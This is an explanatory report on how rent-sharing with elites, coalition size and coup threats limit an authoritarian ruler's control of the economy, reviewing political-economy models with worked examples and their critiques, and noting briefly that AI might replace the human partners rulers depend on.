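# How elite bargains limit a ruler's control of the economy, and what AI changes

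## Why rulers share the economy with elites

In most authoritarian regimes the ruler governs through officials, generals, relatives and business owners, and lets them hold part of the economy in return for their support. Political economists call this rent-sharing. It limits the ruler's control over firms, land and trade, because those who would lose most if he took everything are often able to remove him. Artificial intelligence may change this arrangement by doing some of the administration, intelligence gathering and security work that rulers have so far needed human partners to do.

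Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled mineral-rich Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) from 1965 to 1997, had an easy way to keep the country's mineral wealth for himself, yet he still had to share it. *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2007) describes how he could sell the minerals abroad and have the profits sent to his personal bank accounts in the United States or Europe, without even a working ministry of finance at home. But he spent heavily on patronage, the jobs, payments and favours that a leader gives to supporters. When that money ran low, elites and the population turned against him, according to the Enough Project, an advocacy group.

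In this report, the ruler is the person or inner group with the final say in a regime, whether monarch, party leader or president. The elite are the people whose cooperation the ruler needs and who could help remove him. A badly paid colonel who commands the capital's garrison belongs to the elite in this sense, but a rich shopkeeper does not. An economic fiefdom is a firm, sector, ministry or region whose income or allocation one member of the elite controls. A rent is income above what competition would allow, usually from a privilege that others do not have. *Violence and Social Orders* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2009) uses a slightly wider definition, the return on an asset or a person's work beyond what its best alternative use would bring. For example, someone who would do a job for $10 an hour but not for $9.99, and who gets $15, receives a rent of $5 an hour. The difference between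 the two definitions creates a problem for the book's theory, discussed later.

Economic centralization happens when a ruler takes over ownership, allocation decisions or income that others held. Ownership means legal title, allocation means deciding who gets licences, fuel, jobs or contracts, and income means the money someone ends up with. A ruler can take one of these without the others. For example, a ruler may nationalise a copper mine but let a minister choose the buyers and keep a commission on each sale. The state then owns the mine, but the minister controls its sales and takes some of the income. Or the ruler may leave the mine with a private owner and take most of the profit.

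Controlling the economy can mean holding assets, deciding who gets goods or collecting income, and a ruler who has taken one of these powers has often left the others where they were. In India, North and colleagues report, ration cards intended for the poor often went to people who could pay for them, and those who distributed the cards kept the money. The state ran the scheme, but low-level distributors decided who got the cards and took a good part of the income. In Suriname in the 1990s, the American aluminium company ALCOA ran the operation that brought in most of the country's legitimate export earnings and most of the government's revenue. The company held the asset, while the government drew much of the income.

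### The argument from violence

Many theories of the state try to explain how a single ruler who already has a monopoly of force will use it. A well-known example is the economist Mancur Olson's "stationary bandit", who settles down to tax people he might otherwise have robbed. The economic historian Douglass North once used a model of this kind, but later gave it up in his work with the economist John Joseph Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast. They argue that in most societies several groups can use force, and that even a king is never stronger on his own than the coalition of his peers. In their view, starting with a single ruler skips the hard part, which is explaining how armed people who have no reason to trust each other come to stop fighting.

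The argument begins with two specialists in violence. If either one disarms, the other may kill him, so both stay armed and go on fighting. A promise to stop has little credibility by itself. But suppose they divide their world in two, and each recognises the other's control of the land, labour, resources and trade on his side. Both stay armed, but if the land yields more in peace, each now loses something by fighting. Because each can see that the other would lose too, each can believe that the other will hold back.

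Invented numbers make the logic easier to follow. Let each half yield 10 a year in peace and 4 in a year of war, so that the rent from peace is 6. If the two warlords are equally strong, an attacker has an even chance of ending up with both halves and an even chance of ending up with nothing. On average he gets 10 a year after the war, exactly what he had before it, and he has thrown away 6 for each year of fighting. He stays at home. Now let one of them grow stronger, so that he would win four times out of five. Victory brings him 20 a year, which makes 16 on average, and a short war soon pays for itself. He will fight unless his neighbour hands over a good part of the other half. The division holds only while it roughly matches the balance of force. (The book itself contains no mathematics; formal models of when a coup pays start from a similar comparison.)

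Warlords cannot gather rents alone. They need people to organise production, collect taxes, run trade, settle disputes and conduct worship, and these people also receive privileges. North and colleagues use the term "dominant coalition" for the groups that share the rents and refrain from fighting each other. Most members never carry a weapon, but each has ties to someone who does, in case the arrangement breaks down. Regimes vary widely in how many members the ruler needs and how much he must give them.

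The coalition then has to keep others out, partly because a monopoly on salt earns a rent only while nobody else may sell salt. Exclusion also gives members a stake in the regime. A trading company needs someone to enforce its contracts, and the coalition's courts do so only for members. This makes the company far more profitable than the same people trading on a handshake, and it makes the company's value depend on the coalition's survival. Its owner therefore has a reason to defend the regime that no salary would give him. In *North, Weingast, and Wallis*, the economist Arnold Kling, who admires the theory, compares the result to a crime syndicate that takes in every group with a potential for organised violence and reserves the best positions for its members.

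North, Wallis and Weingast call a society that contains violence in this way a limited access order. They also call it a "natural state", because they think nearly every large society of the past ten thousand years has worked like this. In 2009 they estimated that about 85 per cent of the world's population lived in such orders. The remaining twenty-five or so countries are open access orders, where any citizen who meets impersonal conditions can found a firm or a party, and where competition keeps reducing rents.

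A ruler who takes over his partners' fiefdoms risks civil war. A general who controls the port has a reason to avoid war, but if the ruler takes the port, the general loses that reason and keeps his troops. The bargain protects those who could hurt the coalition, so a partner who loses that ability also loses his bargaining power, which gives the ruler an opening to take his share. North and colleagues list new technology among the shocks that can shift the balance of force and require a new division of rents. They also point out that technology can create new industries, whose privileges a coalition can offer to new members without cutting the share of the old ones. They cite the privatisation of Mexico's telephones as an example.

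### Fragile, basic and mature orders

Limited access orders range from failing states to fairly prosperous democracies, and North and colleagues divide this spectrum into three types.

In a fragile order, every faction has its own armed men, and its share of the rents closely matches its military strength. A faction whose share falls short of its strength demands more or fights for it. Nobody believes the coalition's promises because nobody expects it to last. Haiti, Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia were examples in 2007.

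In a basic order, the state is well established and is the only durable organisation. Anyone who wants to run something complicated has to do it inside the state, and the coalition regards any private organisation as a potential threat. Settled rules develop for the issues most likely to cause conflict, such as succession, tax rates and the division of spoils. North and colleagues' examples included Burma, Cuba and North Korea. The state owned most of the economy in Cuba and North Korea, yet they still count both countries as coalitions that share rents. Elite privileges there go with a post in the party, army or ministry. On this reading, when the state takes over ownership, the bargain with the elite continues inside the state.

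Rulers face a commitment problem because people doubt promises that a ruler would later gain by breaking. A promise not to seize a company has little credibility in a country where no company could do anything about it. A mature order, such as India, South Africa or most of Latin America, has many organisations outside the state, though they still need its approval. These organisations are strong enough to punish a government that breaks its word, so its promises are more credible.

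Countries move backwards along this spectrum as well as forwards. North and colleagues thought in 2007 that Russia, Venezuela and Bolivia were regressing, because their governments were nationalising, controlling or outlawing organisations that had once been independent. They also describe Germany as slipping from a mature order on the threshold of open access in 1913 to something closer to a basic one under the Nazis. In this scheme, economic centralization moves a country from a mature order back towards a basic one. A ruler who centralizes destroys the organisations that made his promises believable, and has to hold his coalition together by other means. The theory doesn't imply that he must fall, since regimes have made this move without collapsing in the process.

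The warning about violence concerns a different kind of change, the market and governance reforms that international donors used to recommend. Competition, open licensing and honest courts all remove rents. Economists see this as removing waste, but North and colleagues argue that it also removes armed groups' reason for keeping the peace. They therefore expect such reforms to meet resistance and, where they take effect, to risk renewed violence. Even people whom the system exploits may hesitate to support reform, because they fear disorder more than exploitation.

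Often the elite leaves the reform in place but makes it ineffective. North and colleagues cite research showing that a central bank's legal independence helped to explain low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing countries, many of which had passed similar laws. This is decent evidence that the same law works differently in different settings, but much weaker evidence that removing rents causes violence. For that claim, the 2007 paper offers an argument and scattered examples.

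North and colleagues do not work through the case that matters most here, a ruler who seizes rents for himself, so applying the warning to him takes a further step. The general loses his port to either a reformer or a grasping ruler. But the reformer spreads the rent among consumers and competitors, while the ruler keeps it and can spend it on a larger guard or a more obedient general.

### Congo under Mobutu

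The collection *In the Shadow of Violence* (2012) applied the framework to individual countries. Its chapter on Congo, Kaiser and Wolters's *Fragile States, Elites, and Rents in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC)*, describes a country four times the size of France, with 68 million people and some 250 ethnic groups. After independence in 1960, the country went through political turmoil and attempts by regions to secede. Mobutu brought a period of stability when he formally became president in 1965, and natural resource extraction was central to how the country was governed in every phase of his regime.

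In the framework's terms, many groups could fight, as the secession attempts had shown. Mineral money gave a ruler something to share with them. Mobutu centralized a large part of that income and passed some of it on, but he did not give his partners secure possession of the mines. Their support depended on his payments, and he lost it when the money ran short. The regime collapsed in 1997, and one of Africa's most extensive wars since the end of the Cold War followed. The United Nations sent peacekeepers in 1999 and, according to Kaiser and Wolters, still had almost twenty thousand troops there in 2012.

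The sequence fits the theory well, but Rwanda and Uganda invaded at the same time, after Mobutu backed the former Rwandan army and the militias that had carried out the 1994 genocide and fled across the border. The Enough Project's account of his fall includes both the fraying of his network and the invasion. One country's history cannot show whether the regime would have survived an invasion if he had still been paying his supporters, or the loss of money without an invasion. It does show that a ruler can take a great deal of income and last more than thirty years, so long as he keeps paying it out.

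### Objections

The theory that rulers share rents with factions capable of violence is often argued in a circle. The ruler's payments to a faction are taken as evidence that it had the capacity for violence, and that capacity is then used to explain the payments. Argued this way, the theory can't be proved wrong, because a coalition that holds is assumed to have divided its rents correctly and one that breaks up is assumed to have divided them wrongly. The wide definition of rent makes the problem worse. It counts every gain from peace as a rent, so the claim that rents keep the peace means little more than that people keep the peace when they benefit from it.

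A reasonable answer is to measure force separately, by counting a faction's troops, weapons and foreign backers before a crisis and then checking whether its share of the rents reflects that strength. The secession attempts in Congo are independent evidence of force because they came before Mobutu's payments. The theory also predicts that a country with several well-armed factions should not be able to strip them all of their privileges and stay at peace, so a clear case of that would seriously weaken it. The narrower definition of rent helps too, because records show who holds an exclusive licence.

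North, Wallis and Weingast largely concede that their theory is hard to test. They describe *Violence and Social Orders* as a conceptual framework, without a formal model that would generate explicit tests, and its historical cases as illustrations. They add that violence has no simple measure, because a threat can work without anyone being killed. The book contains cross-country figures for 184 countries between 1950 and 2004. Income per head rose in 84 per cent of years in rich countries that do not depend on oil, and in 66 per cent of years in countries with incomes below $20,000. The poorer countries grew faster in their good years (5.35 per cent against 3.88) and shrank much faster in their bad ones (4.88 per cent against 2.33). Limited access orders that kept breaking down would produce this pattern, but so would bad harvests, volatile export prices or foreign invasions, so the figures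 are weak evidence on whether rents hold coalitions together.

Gray (2015) argues in *Access Orders and the 'New' New Institutional Economics of Development* that because North and colleagues treat threatened and actual violence as one thing, their theory is of little use for understanding violence itself and cannot distinguish a failed negotiation from an opportunistic brawl. She also doubts the value of a category that includes both Tanzania in the 1970s and Nazi Germany. The first objection is easy to answer for present purposes, because a ruler mostly fears the threat of violence from his generals, and a theory of rent-sharing has to count threats. The second objection is stronger. The three types were meant to address it, but the boundaries between them are loose, as North and colleagues partly admit when they call the types a simple taxonomy.

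Gray also questions the argument's premise that peace pays better than war. The economist Christopher Cramer has argued that violence can itself be a way of getting rich. A militia that lives off a smuggling route, for example, may earn more from war than from peace, and then it has no rent from peace to deter it from fighting. North and colleagues can consistently answer that they would expect fighting in such a case, but their argument then depends heavily on whether peace pays in a given economy. Gray argues that their account is weakest here because it leaves production, accumulation and growth largely unexplained.

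The economist Mushtaq Khan explains many of the same facts starting from the balance of power. His work on "political settlements" predates that of North, Wallis and Weingast, who acknowledge his influence. In Gray's account of his view, a political settlement is a combination of power and institutions that fit each other well enough to last. It breaks down if the distribution of income drifts too far from the distribution of power. In poor countries the capitalist sector is small and yields few profits, so the state cannot afford to enforce its formal rules, and powerful groups protect their incomes informally through networks of patrons and clients. In rich countries the formal rules hold because they protect capitalists' profits, which in turn pay for the rules.

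Both approaches lead to the same warning about reforms that ignore who is powerful, but they differ over where power comes from. North and colleagues trace it to the capacity for violence, and see rents as what elites receive for not using that capacity. Khan treats force as one source of power among several, alongside traditional hierarchies, ideas and a group's experience of organising politically. His account better explains why rulers cannot ignore some elites who have no soldiers. It is still circular, though, since a group's power is no easier to observe in advance than its capacity for violence. North and colleagues might also reply that organisers matter to a ruler because they can create disorder, which their definition of the dominant coalition already covers.

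North's and Khan's accounts differ on whom a ruler has to worry about. In North's account, the threat comes from people who command troops or have friends who do. Khan's account adds clan elders and party organisers who can bring out large crowds. Taking away an elder's or organiser's income may not weaken them much, because their following never depended on that income alone.

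## How many supporters a ruler needs and what they cost

A ruler pays his supporters partly to stop rivals from buying their support. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, builds a general theory on this competition. In this theory, what supporters receive depends on how many of them the ruler needs and how easily a new ruler could do without them. Supporters can be paid even if they pose no threat of violence, whereas North and colleagues explain the elite's share of the rents by the violence it could cause.

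Selectorate theory describes every regime by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone whose support a ruler could draw on. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate. In a one-party state, it may be the party's members, and the ruler needs only a small, powerful group of them.

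Rulers can reward people with private goods, such as monopolies, kickbacks and economic fiefdoms, which they give to some and withhold from others. They can also provide public goods, such as national defence and the rule of law, which benefit everyone. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) give an example in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. A leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, she can give them $100 each instead, and they prefer the money. If she needs 100, she can give them only $10 each, and they prefer the public good. Their preference switches at 50 supporters, when each share is worth $20.

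Many policies mix the two kinds of good. The political scientist Robert Bates described how many African governments bought farmers' crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and kept production up with cheap loans, fertiliser and seed. A higher price would have helped every farmer, but subsidies let the government choose which farmers to help.

### Why supporters stay loyal

A challenger in this model can offer more than the ruler and still fail. In each round the ruler names his coalition and what he will pay it, a challenger makes a counter-offer, and the members of the selectorate choose between them. The ruler loses power only if fewer than W of his supporters stay with him and at least W people back the challenger.

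A challenger is at a disadvantage because he can't promise to keep the people who bring him to power. The article assumes that every leader prefers some people to others, for reasons such as friendship or shared ideology. The present ruler's preferences are known because he has already picked his supporters, but the challenger's stay unknown until he takes office, when he can replace the people who helped him with his own favourites. A defector's chance of a lasting place is therefore W/S, where W is the number of supporters a ruler needs and S is the number of people he can choose them from. If a ruler needs 10 people out of 1,000, the chance is one in a hundred.

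So a supporter considering defecting weighs one large payment now against a smaller income he expects to keep. The lower W/S is, the more he risks by defecting and the less the ruler has to pay him.

### A worked example

The version below simplifies the article's condition for keeping supporters loyal so that it can be solved by hand. It leaves out public goods, counts money at face value, and ignores personal ties except as the reason a new ruler may drop people.

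Let the ruler's budget (R) be 100 a year and the selectorate 1,000 people. The discount factor (d) is 0.9, so a payment due next year is worth 0.9 of the same payment today. A payment of g every year forever is worth 10g if it starts now and 9g if it starts next year.

Suppose first that the ruler needs 100 supporters:

- A supporter who stays loyal receives g every year, which is worth 10g.
- A supporter who defects can receive 1 this year, because the challenger can promise his whole first budget of 100 to the 100 people he needs. After that the challenger pays g like any other ruler, but the defector has only a 100 in 1,000 chance of still being in the coalition. That chance is worth 0.1 × 9g, or 0.9g.
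- The ruler keeps his supporter if 10g is at least 1 + 0.9g. The smallest payment that does this is 1/9.1, or about 0.11.

A hundred payments of 0.11 come to about 11, so the ruler keeps 89 of his 100. The same steps with letters in place of numbers give the coalition's total bill:

W × g = R(1 − d) / (1 − dW/S)

| Supporters needed (W) | Defector's chance of a lasting place (W/S) | Payment per head | Total bill | Left for the ruler |
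|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 0.036 | 18.2 | 81.8 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.110 | 11.0 | 89.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.009 | 10.1 | 89.9 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 10.009 | 10.0 | 90.0 |

A ruler saves little by shrinking his coalition unless he can do without supporters entirely. If his budget is 100, cutting the coalition from 100 people to one lowers the cost of their support only from about 11 to 10. A challenger can offer the entire budget to however many people matter, so one indispensable supporter can demand about as much as a hundred could together. If machines took over the work of a ruler's officials and soldiers, replacing the last person he needed, perhaps an engineer, would save him about ten times as much as replacing the other 99 combined.

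Shrinking the coalition from 100 members to 10 raises each remaining member's income ninefold, so members who feel safe have a reason to go along with a purge of their colleagues.

The cost of support also depends on the size of the selectorate. A junta that needs 10 officers out of a possible 20 pays 18.2, as much as a ruler who needs 500 people out of 1,000. The same 10 officers would cost only 10.1 if the junta could replace them from a pool of 1,000. A ruler does best with a small coalition and a large pool of possible replacements.

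### What the figures depend on

The floor of 10 comes from the discount factor. If supporters value next year's payment at half of this year's, a coalition of 100 costs 52.6 and the floor rises to 50. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that patient supporters end up with less, because they put more weight on the future income that only the present ruler can guarantee.

Supporters also stop valuing that future income if they doubt the ruler will be there to pay it. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) gives the example of Robert Mugabe, who kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army and elite for most of his 37 years in power while the economy collapsed. In their account, his supporters turned on him when his health declined and they feared his wife would succeed him.

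The bill stays low only if supporters also trust the ruler to keep them. If the 100 members expect a single purge next year, in which each has a one in ten chance of losing his place, this year's bill rises from 11 to about 21. If each has an even chance of losing his place, it rises to about 60. A ruler who seizes one supporter's company may have to pay the others more, if they take the seizure as a sign that their own places are no longer safe.

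The model also assumes that a change of ruler puts every place in the coalition at risk. In some regimes, a party or royal family protects its members whoever is in charge. If insiders had a four in five chance of keeping their places under a new ruler, a coalition of 100 would cost 35.7, more than three times as much as before. *Making Autocracy Work*, a theoretical paper with case studies, treats this security as the condition for good government without elections, because insiders can remove a bad leader only if their own hold on power doesn't depend too much on him. Leaders changed more often in the autocracies the paper classes as successful than in the others, which is consistent with this argument.

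The model assumes that the total paid to supporters is a fixed share of the budget, so a ruler who doubles his budget to 200 pays his 100 supporters 22 in total and keeps 178. Taken literally, this means that he can safely take back any fiefdom worth more to its holder than the going rate for loyalty. But the model also assumes that supporters can only choose between the ruler and an outside challenger, and that they have no troops and cannot take power themselves. A guard commander who can seize the palace doesn't need to worry about whether the next ruler will like him, so the formula probably greatly underestimates what the ruler must pay him.

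(The formula also applies only if the ruler needs no more than about half of the selectorate. Above that, he has to stop a rival from assembling a coalition at all, and the model works differently.)

### Testing the theory

The 2003 book tested the theory across countries using values of W and S derived largely from Polity, a data set that scores how democratic each country's institutions are. W could take five values and S three, and the book called these measures "crude and primitive". It reported that larger coalitions went with higher government spending, faster growth, more civil liberties and better health. It estimated that people in countries with the largest coalitions lived nearly 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest.

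Large coalitions are mostly found in democracies, and the correlation between the two in the data was 0.8. *The Logic of Political Survival* therefore had to show that coalition size (W) explained something that democracy did not. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that the book's statistical method could not do this. A regression normally credits neither of two overlapping variables with the part they share. The book instead removed from each country's democracy score everything that W and selectorate size (S) could predict, and used only the remainder as its control. This gave W the credit for the whole overlap. Clarke and Stone prove that the estimated effect of W is then the same as if democracy had been left out.

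Clarke and Stone reran the book's main tests using the actual scores for democracy, income and the other controls that the book had adjusted. Of the 70 estimated effects, 33 either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. In the book, government spending was higher under the largest coalitions than under the smallest by 2.3 per cent of national income, but in the rerun it was lower by 4.5 per cent. The book's estimate for life expectancy was more than four times as large as the rerun's. Clarke and Stone acknowledge that the theory may be right and that the data may be at fault.

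*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008), a reply from the theory's originators in the same year, accepts the criticism of the method but rejects the conclusion. It reports new tests that control for the elements of democracy not already contained in W. Coalition size had the predicted effect, at a statistically significant level, on 28 of 31 public and private goods. The remaining disagreement is about which control is fair. Controlling for the whole democracy score also removes part of W, because both come from the same data, while controlling only for the rest can attribute to W the effects of anything else that comes with competitive elections. I don't expect any regression on these measures to settle this, since they overlap by construction.

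Clarke and Stone report a correlation of 0.99 between the book's measures of W, the size of the coalition, and W/S, the defector's chance of a lasting place. This matters more for the price of loyalty than the previous weakness in the data, because the ruler's saving in the worked example comes entirely from W/S. Tests with these measures could not separate the effect of W/S from that of W, so they provide little evidence on whether fear of exclusion lowers what a ruler must pay supporters.

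### Counting supporters in autocracies

Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, doubt that the theory's main concepts are much use for autocracies, where formal rules for replacing a leader are often missing or make no difference. A prime minister can work out from electoral law roughly how many votes she needs, but no law specifies whether a dictator needs five generals or fifty, and he may find out only in a crisis. Gallagher and Hanson also see a problem in measuring the selectorate and the coalition in such regimes.

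Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who helped develop the theory, introduced a finer measure in *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022). It uses data from V-Dem, a project in which country experts score political institutions as far back as 1789. The measure averages four scores: how independent the election authority is, how independent opposition parties are, how hard it is to form or join a party, and whether succession runs through a family, the military or a single party. It ranges from 0 to 1 and takes thousands of values, compared with five for the earlier measure. It generally accounted for 30 government policies better than eight common measures of regime type did, including among non-democracies.

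This partly answers the complaint about crude data but leaves the conceptual objection largely in place. Three of the four scores concern elections and parties, so they are little help in estimating how many generals a dictator needs. A score of 0.1 is also not a number of people, so it cannot be used in the formula above.

Other researchers have tried to count supporters more directly. *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* measures W as the population share of the ethnic groups represented in a country's executive, and S as the share of all groups that face no political discrimination. This gives real proportions for both democracies and autocracies. But it counts every member of a ruling group as a supporter the ruler needs, including farmers with no influence over him.

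In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) drew on about 1,000 country experts to estimate the size of the coalitions behind some 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. They count a group as a supporter if it backs the regime and the regime would be substantially more likely to fall without its backing. By this measure, autocracies have smaller coalitions than democracies on average, but the size varies widely among autocracies, and their institutions explain only part of that variation. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that using institutions as a proxy for coalition size introduces considerable error, which counts against the older measure and probably against the V-Dem one too. They also find that autocracies' coalitions grew over the twentieth century, which suggests that rulers cannot always keep their coalitions as small as they want.

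Some evidence suggests that rulers try to shrink their coalitions when they feel threatened from inside. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated the yearly risk of a coup and of a revolution in 162 countries, using the leader's health and time in office, economic growth, protests and existing institutions. They then tracked each country's coalition score, which runs from 0 to 1, over the following years. The score fell by about 0.04 where the estimated coup risk was ten percentage points higher, and rose by about 0.014 where the risk of revolution was ten points higher. The response to coup risk was concentrated in regimes with mid-sized coalitions, so the result is weaker evidence about the most closed dictatorships.

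The risk estimates are weak, since the statistical models explain less than 10 per cent of the variation within countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect this because they think rulers prevent the coups they can see coming. They may be right, but a poor model of coups would perform just as badly. Their coalition score measures how open a country's institutions are, so a fall in the score may mean that a ruler has banned a party or weakened the election authority, while he still depends on as many generals as before.

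## When taking more provokes a coup

A garrison commander who loses his share of the economy can try to overthrow the ruler himself, a possibility that selectorate theory leaves out. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in their survey *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite a count in which coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Models of this threat differ on when a ruler can take more than his agreed share and survive.

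Most of these models start from the commitment problem. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, point out that a ruler and his allies cannot take a dispute to an independent court, because a court strong enough to enforce their bargain would limit the power they want to keep. If the ruler cheats, his allies can only try to replace him. That is too dangerous to do over every missing payment, so he can cheat a little.

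### Grabs that partners cannot see clearly

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the political scientist Milan Svolik models how a dictator's small power grabs add up. The dictator shares power with a ruling coalition and can use his position to gain power at its expense, for example by putting his own men in charge of a ministry's budget. The coalition threatens a coup to deter him, but it can't fully observe what he does and may mistake a power grab for a routine reshuffle. Each successful grab also makes a later coup less likely to work.

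As an invented example, suppose a ruler needs three successful grabs to become too strong to remove, and his partners notice each grab half the time and overthrow him whenever they do. He has a one in eight chance of becoming too strong to remove. If his partners notice nine grabs in ten, his chance falls to one in a thousand. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the ruler's partners can still threaten him, and "established" once they can't.

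In the example, seven of every eight rulers who try this are overthrown. The eighth may then rule for decades, so anyone who studies only long-lived dictators will conclude that taking everything is safe. Svolik's later book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, cites Saddam Hussein as a dictator who established a personal autocracy and stayed in power for decades.

### Councils and parties

Boix and Svolik's model adds the difficulty of organising a rebellion. Many local notables, none of whom matters much alone, hold whatever power the ruler doesn't. To stay in office, he needs a coalition with some minimum share of all power, say 60 per cent. If he holds 30 per cent, he has to recruit allies with another 30. The notables together hold 70 per cent, so they could govern without him.

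If his share rises to 45 per cent, he still needs allies, but the notables hold only 55 per cent, which is too little to govern without him. At 60 per cent, he can govern without allies. On these assumptions, a ruler becomes irreplaceable at a smaller share than he needs to govern alone.

The allies' decision to rebel also depends on what each expects the others to do. Let a loyal ally receive 10, let the punishment for a failed rebellion cost 20, and let a rebellion succeed if half the allies join. A challenger makes an offer in secret, and each ally hears a slightly different version of it. An ally who is just undecided has no idea how many others will join, so he gives the rebellion an even chance:

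- If he stays loyal, he has an even chance of receiving 10, which is worth 5.
- If he rebels, he receives the challenger's offer but has an even chance of a punishment of 20, so rebelling is worth the offer minus 10. (The model lets a defeated challenger go on rewarding his followers, perhaps in exile.)
- He therefore rebels if the offer is above 15.

If the ruler stops paying, staying loyal is worth nothing and an offer above 10 is enough. In general, the offer that tips the allies is

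share of allies who must join × (payment for loyalty + punishment for failure)

If the ruler is so strong that a coup needs nine in ten of his allies, a challenger must offer 27 when the ruler pays his allies and 18 when he doesn't. Even when he pays nothing, he is harder to overthrow than the weaker ruler who pays in full, so once he is this strong he can safely keep his allies' income.

Until then, even an honest ruler risks rebellion. In bad years there is nothing to share, and allies who receive nothing can't tell whether the money ran out or the ruler kept it. If they always accepted his excuse, he would use it every year, so they sometimes have to rebel against a ruler who has kept his word. Boix and Svolik argue that politburos, governing councils and legislatures reduce this risk, because regular meetings under settled rules show the allies how much there was to share and whether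 the ruler has broken the rules.

Ruling parties can do something similar. In a model by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach and the economist Philip Keefer, which Egorov and Sonin summarise, party insiders learn when the leadership seizes another insider's property, so they have a reason to defend one another. But the leadership can rob outsiders one at a time without the others knowing.

The economist Roger Myerson puts more weight on expectations. In his 2008 article *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem*, he argues that lieutenants support a leader partly because they expect each other to. They can't trust him to reward them after he wins, so he has to accept limits on his authority in advance. They then support him only if he respects those limits. Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations could decide something as dangerous as a rebellion, and think it depends on who has power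 and what supporters receive.

This disagreement affects whether a ruler can safely abolish his council. In Myerson's account, openly breaking with the council is dangerous in itself, because it prompts every lieutenant to withdraw support at the same time. Boix and Svolik think a ruler can do it safely if he has already become strong enough, and they predict that rulers abandon such institutions when power shifts markedly in their favour.

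Boix and Svolik tested that prediction with data on legislatures in dictatorships. They used two stand-ins for shifts in the balance of power, the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War. Both affected whether a dictatorship had a legislature, in the predicted direction. Leaders with legislatures also lasted longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns. This is modest support, because both stand-ins could affect legislatures in other ways, and a ruler who already feels secure may be more willing to have a legislature.

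### Partners with strengths of 3, 4 and 5

A regime may also depend on a few powerful people who know roughly how strong the others are. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this case in 2008. In their model, any group with more than half of the total strength can eliminate everyone else, and nobody can make a binding promise about what he will do afterwards.

Suppose the ruler has a strength of 5 and his two partners have strengths of 3 and 4. Any two of them together are stronger than the third. But once only two are left, the stronger can eliminate the weaker, so the weaker member of any pair refuses to join. The partner with 3 won't move against the ruler because the partner with 4 could then eliminate him. For the same reason, neither partner will help the ruler against the other. All three survive and divide the income in proportion to their strength.

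If the ruler's strength rises from 5 to 6, nothing changes, because his partners have a combined strength of 7. If it rises to 8, he no longer needs an accomplice, so he eliminates both partners and keeps everything.

Egorov and Sonin also consider a version where holding office adds 1 to the leader's strength in each period. When he reaches 7, his partners can see that in the next period he will have 8 and be strong enough to get rid of them. They replace him while they still can, though each loses a little by doing so, and give the office to the weakest partner, whose strength then begins to grow. If the leader's strength jumped from 5 to 8, his partners would not have this warning.

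If strength depends on income, taking a partner's fiefdom shifts the balance of power faster than growth from outside. A ruler with 5 units would need more than 2 extra from an oil discovery or a foreign ally to outweigh his partners' 7. But if he takes 2 units from the partner who has 4, he has 7 and his partners have 5 between them. So the partner with 3 has a strong reason to defend the other partner's fiefdom. This case goes beyond the published example, but it follows from the same rules.

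A ruler can also be safe with less than half of the total strength. If he has 20 and four others have 3, 4, 5 and 10, they outweigh him by 22 to 20. But the one with 10 refuses to join a plot, because the other three would have 12 together and could eliminate him next. Acemoglu and his co-authors use these numbers to retell Stalin's succession. After Stalin dies, the three weakest (Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin) remove Beria, who has 10. Because they chose the numbers to fit the story, the example illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

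The model's weakness is its assumption that everyone knows everyone's strength and that the stronger side always wins. A real general can't tell whether the ruler has reached 7 or 8, and if he guesses wrong, he either starts an unnecessary coup or waits too long.

### Setting partners against each other

Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier published a model of divide-and-rule in 2004. In Egorov and Sonin's summary, the ruler takes resources from those who would depose him and gives them to those who support the status quo.

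Suppose, for example, that two groups each earn 20 a year and the ruler takes 12 from each. Together they could remove him, and each would then keep its whole 20. If the first group calls for his removal, he takes all of its income for that year and offers it to the second group, along with a year free of tax. The second group can accept and have 40 that year and 8 a year afterwards, or join the revolt and have 20 every year. If it values each year's money at half the previous year's, accepting is worth 48 and revolting 40, so it accepts.

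The first group can foresee this, so it never calls for a revolt. The ruler keeps taking 24 of the 40 and never has to pay the bribe. But if the groups value next year's money at nine-tenths of this year's, the bribe is worth 112 and the revolt 200, and he can no longer stop them from joining forces. He can safely take more while the groups are impatient and he can act before they unite.

Fear can keep a ruler's supporters loyal without bribes. In a model by the economist Gerard Padró i Miquel, they put up with being robbed because they worry that the next ruler would favour the other group.

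Rich elites can try to avoid the problem by choosing a weak ruler. In Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin's 2009 model of dictators and oligarchs, the oligarchs would benefit from a leader who could stop them wasting resources in fights over rents. But a leader strong enough to do that could also seize their property, so they more often choose a weak one and put up with the fighting. Only a strong ruler can centralize safely, but choosing a weak one may not protect the oligarchs if they misjudge him or if he gains strength after taking office.

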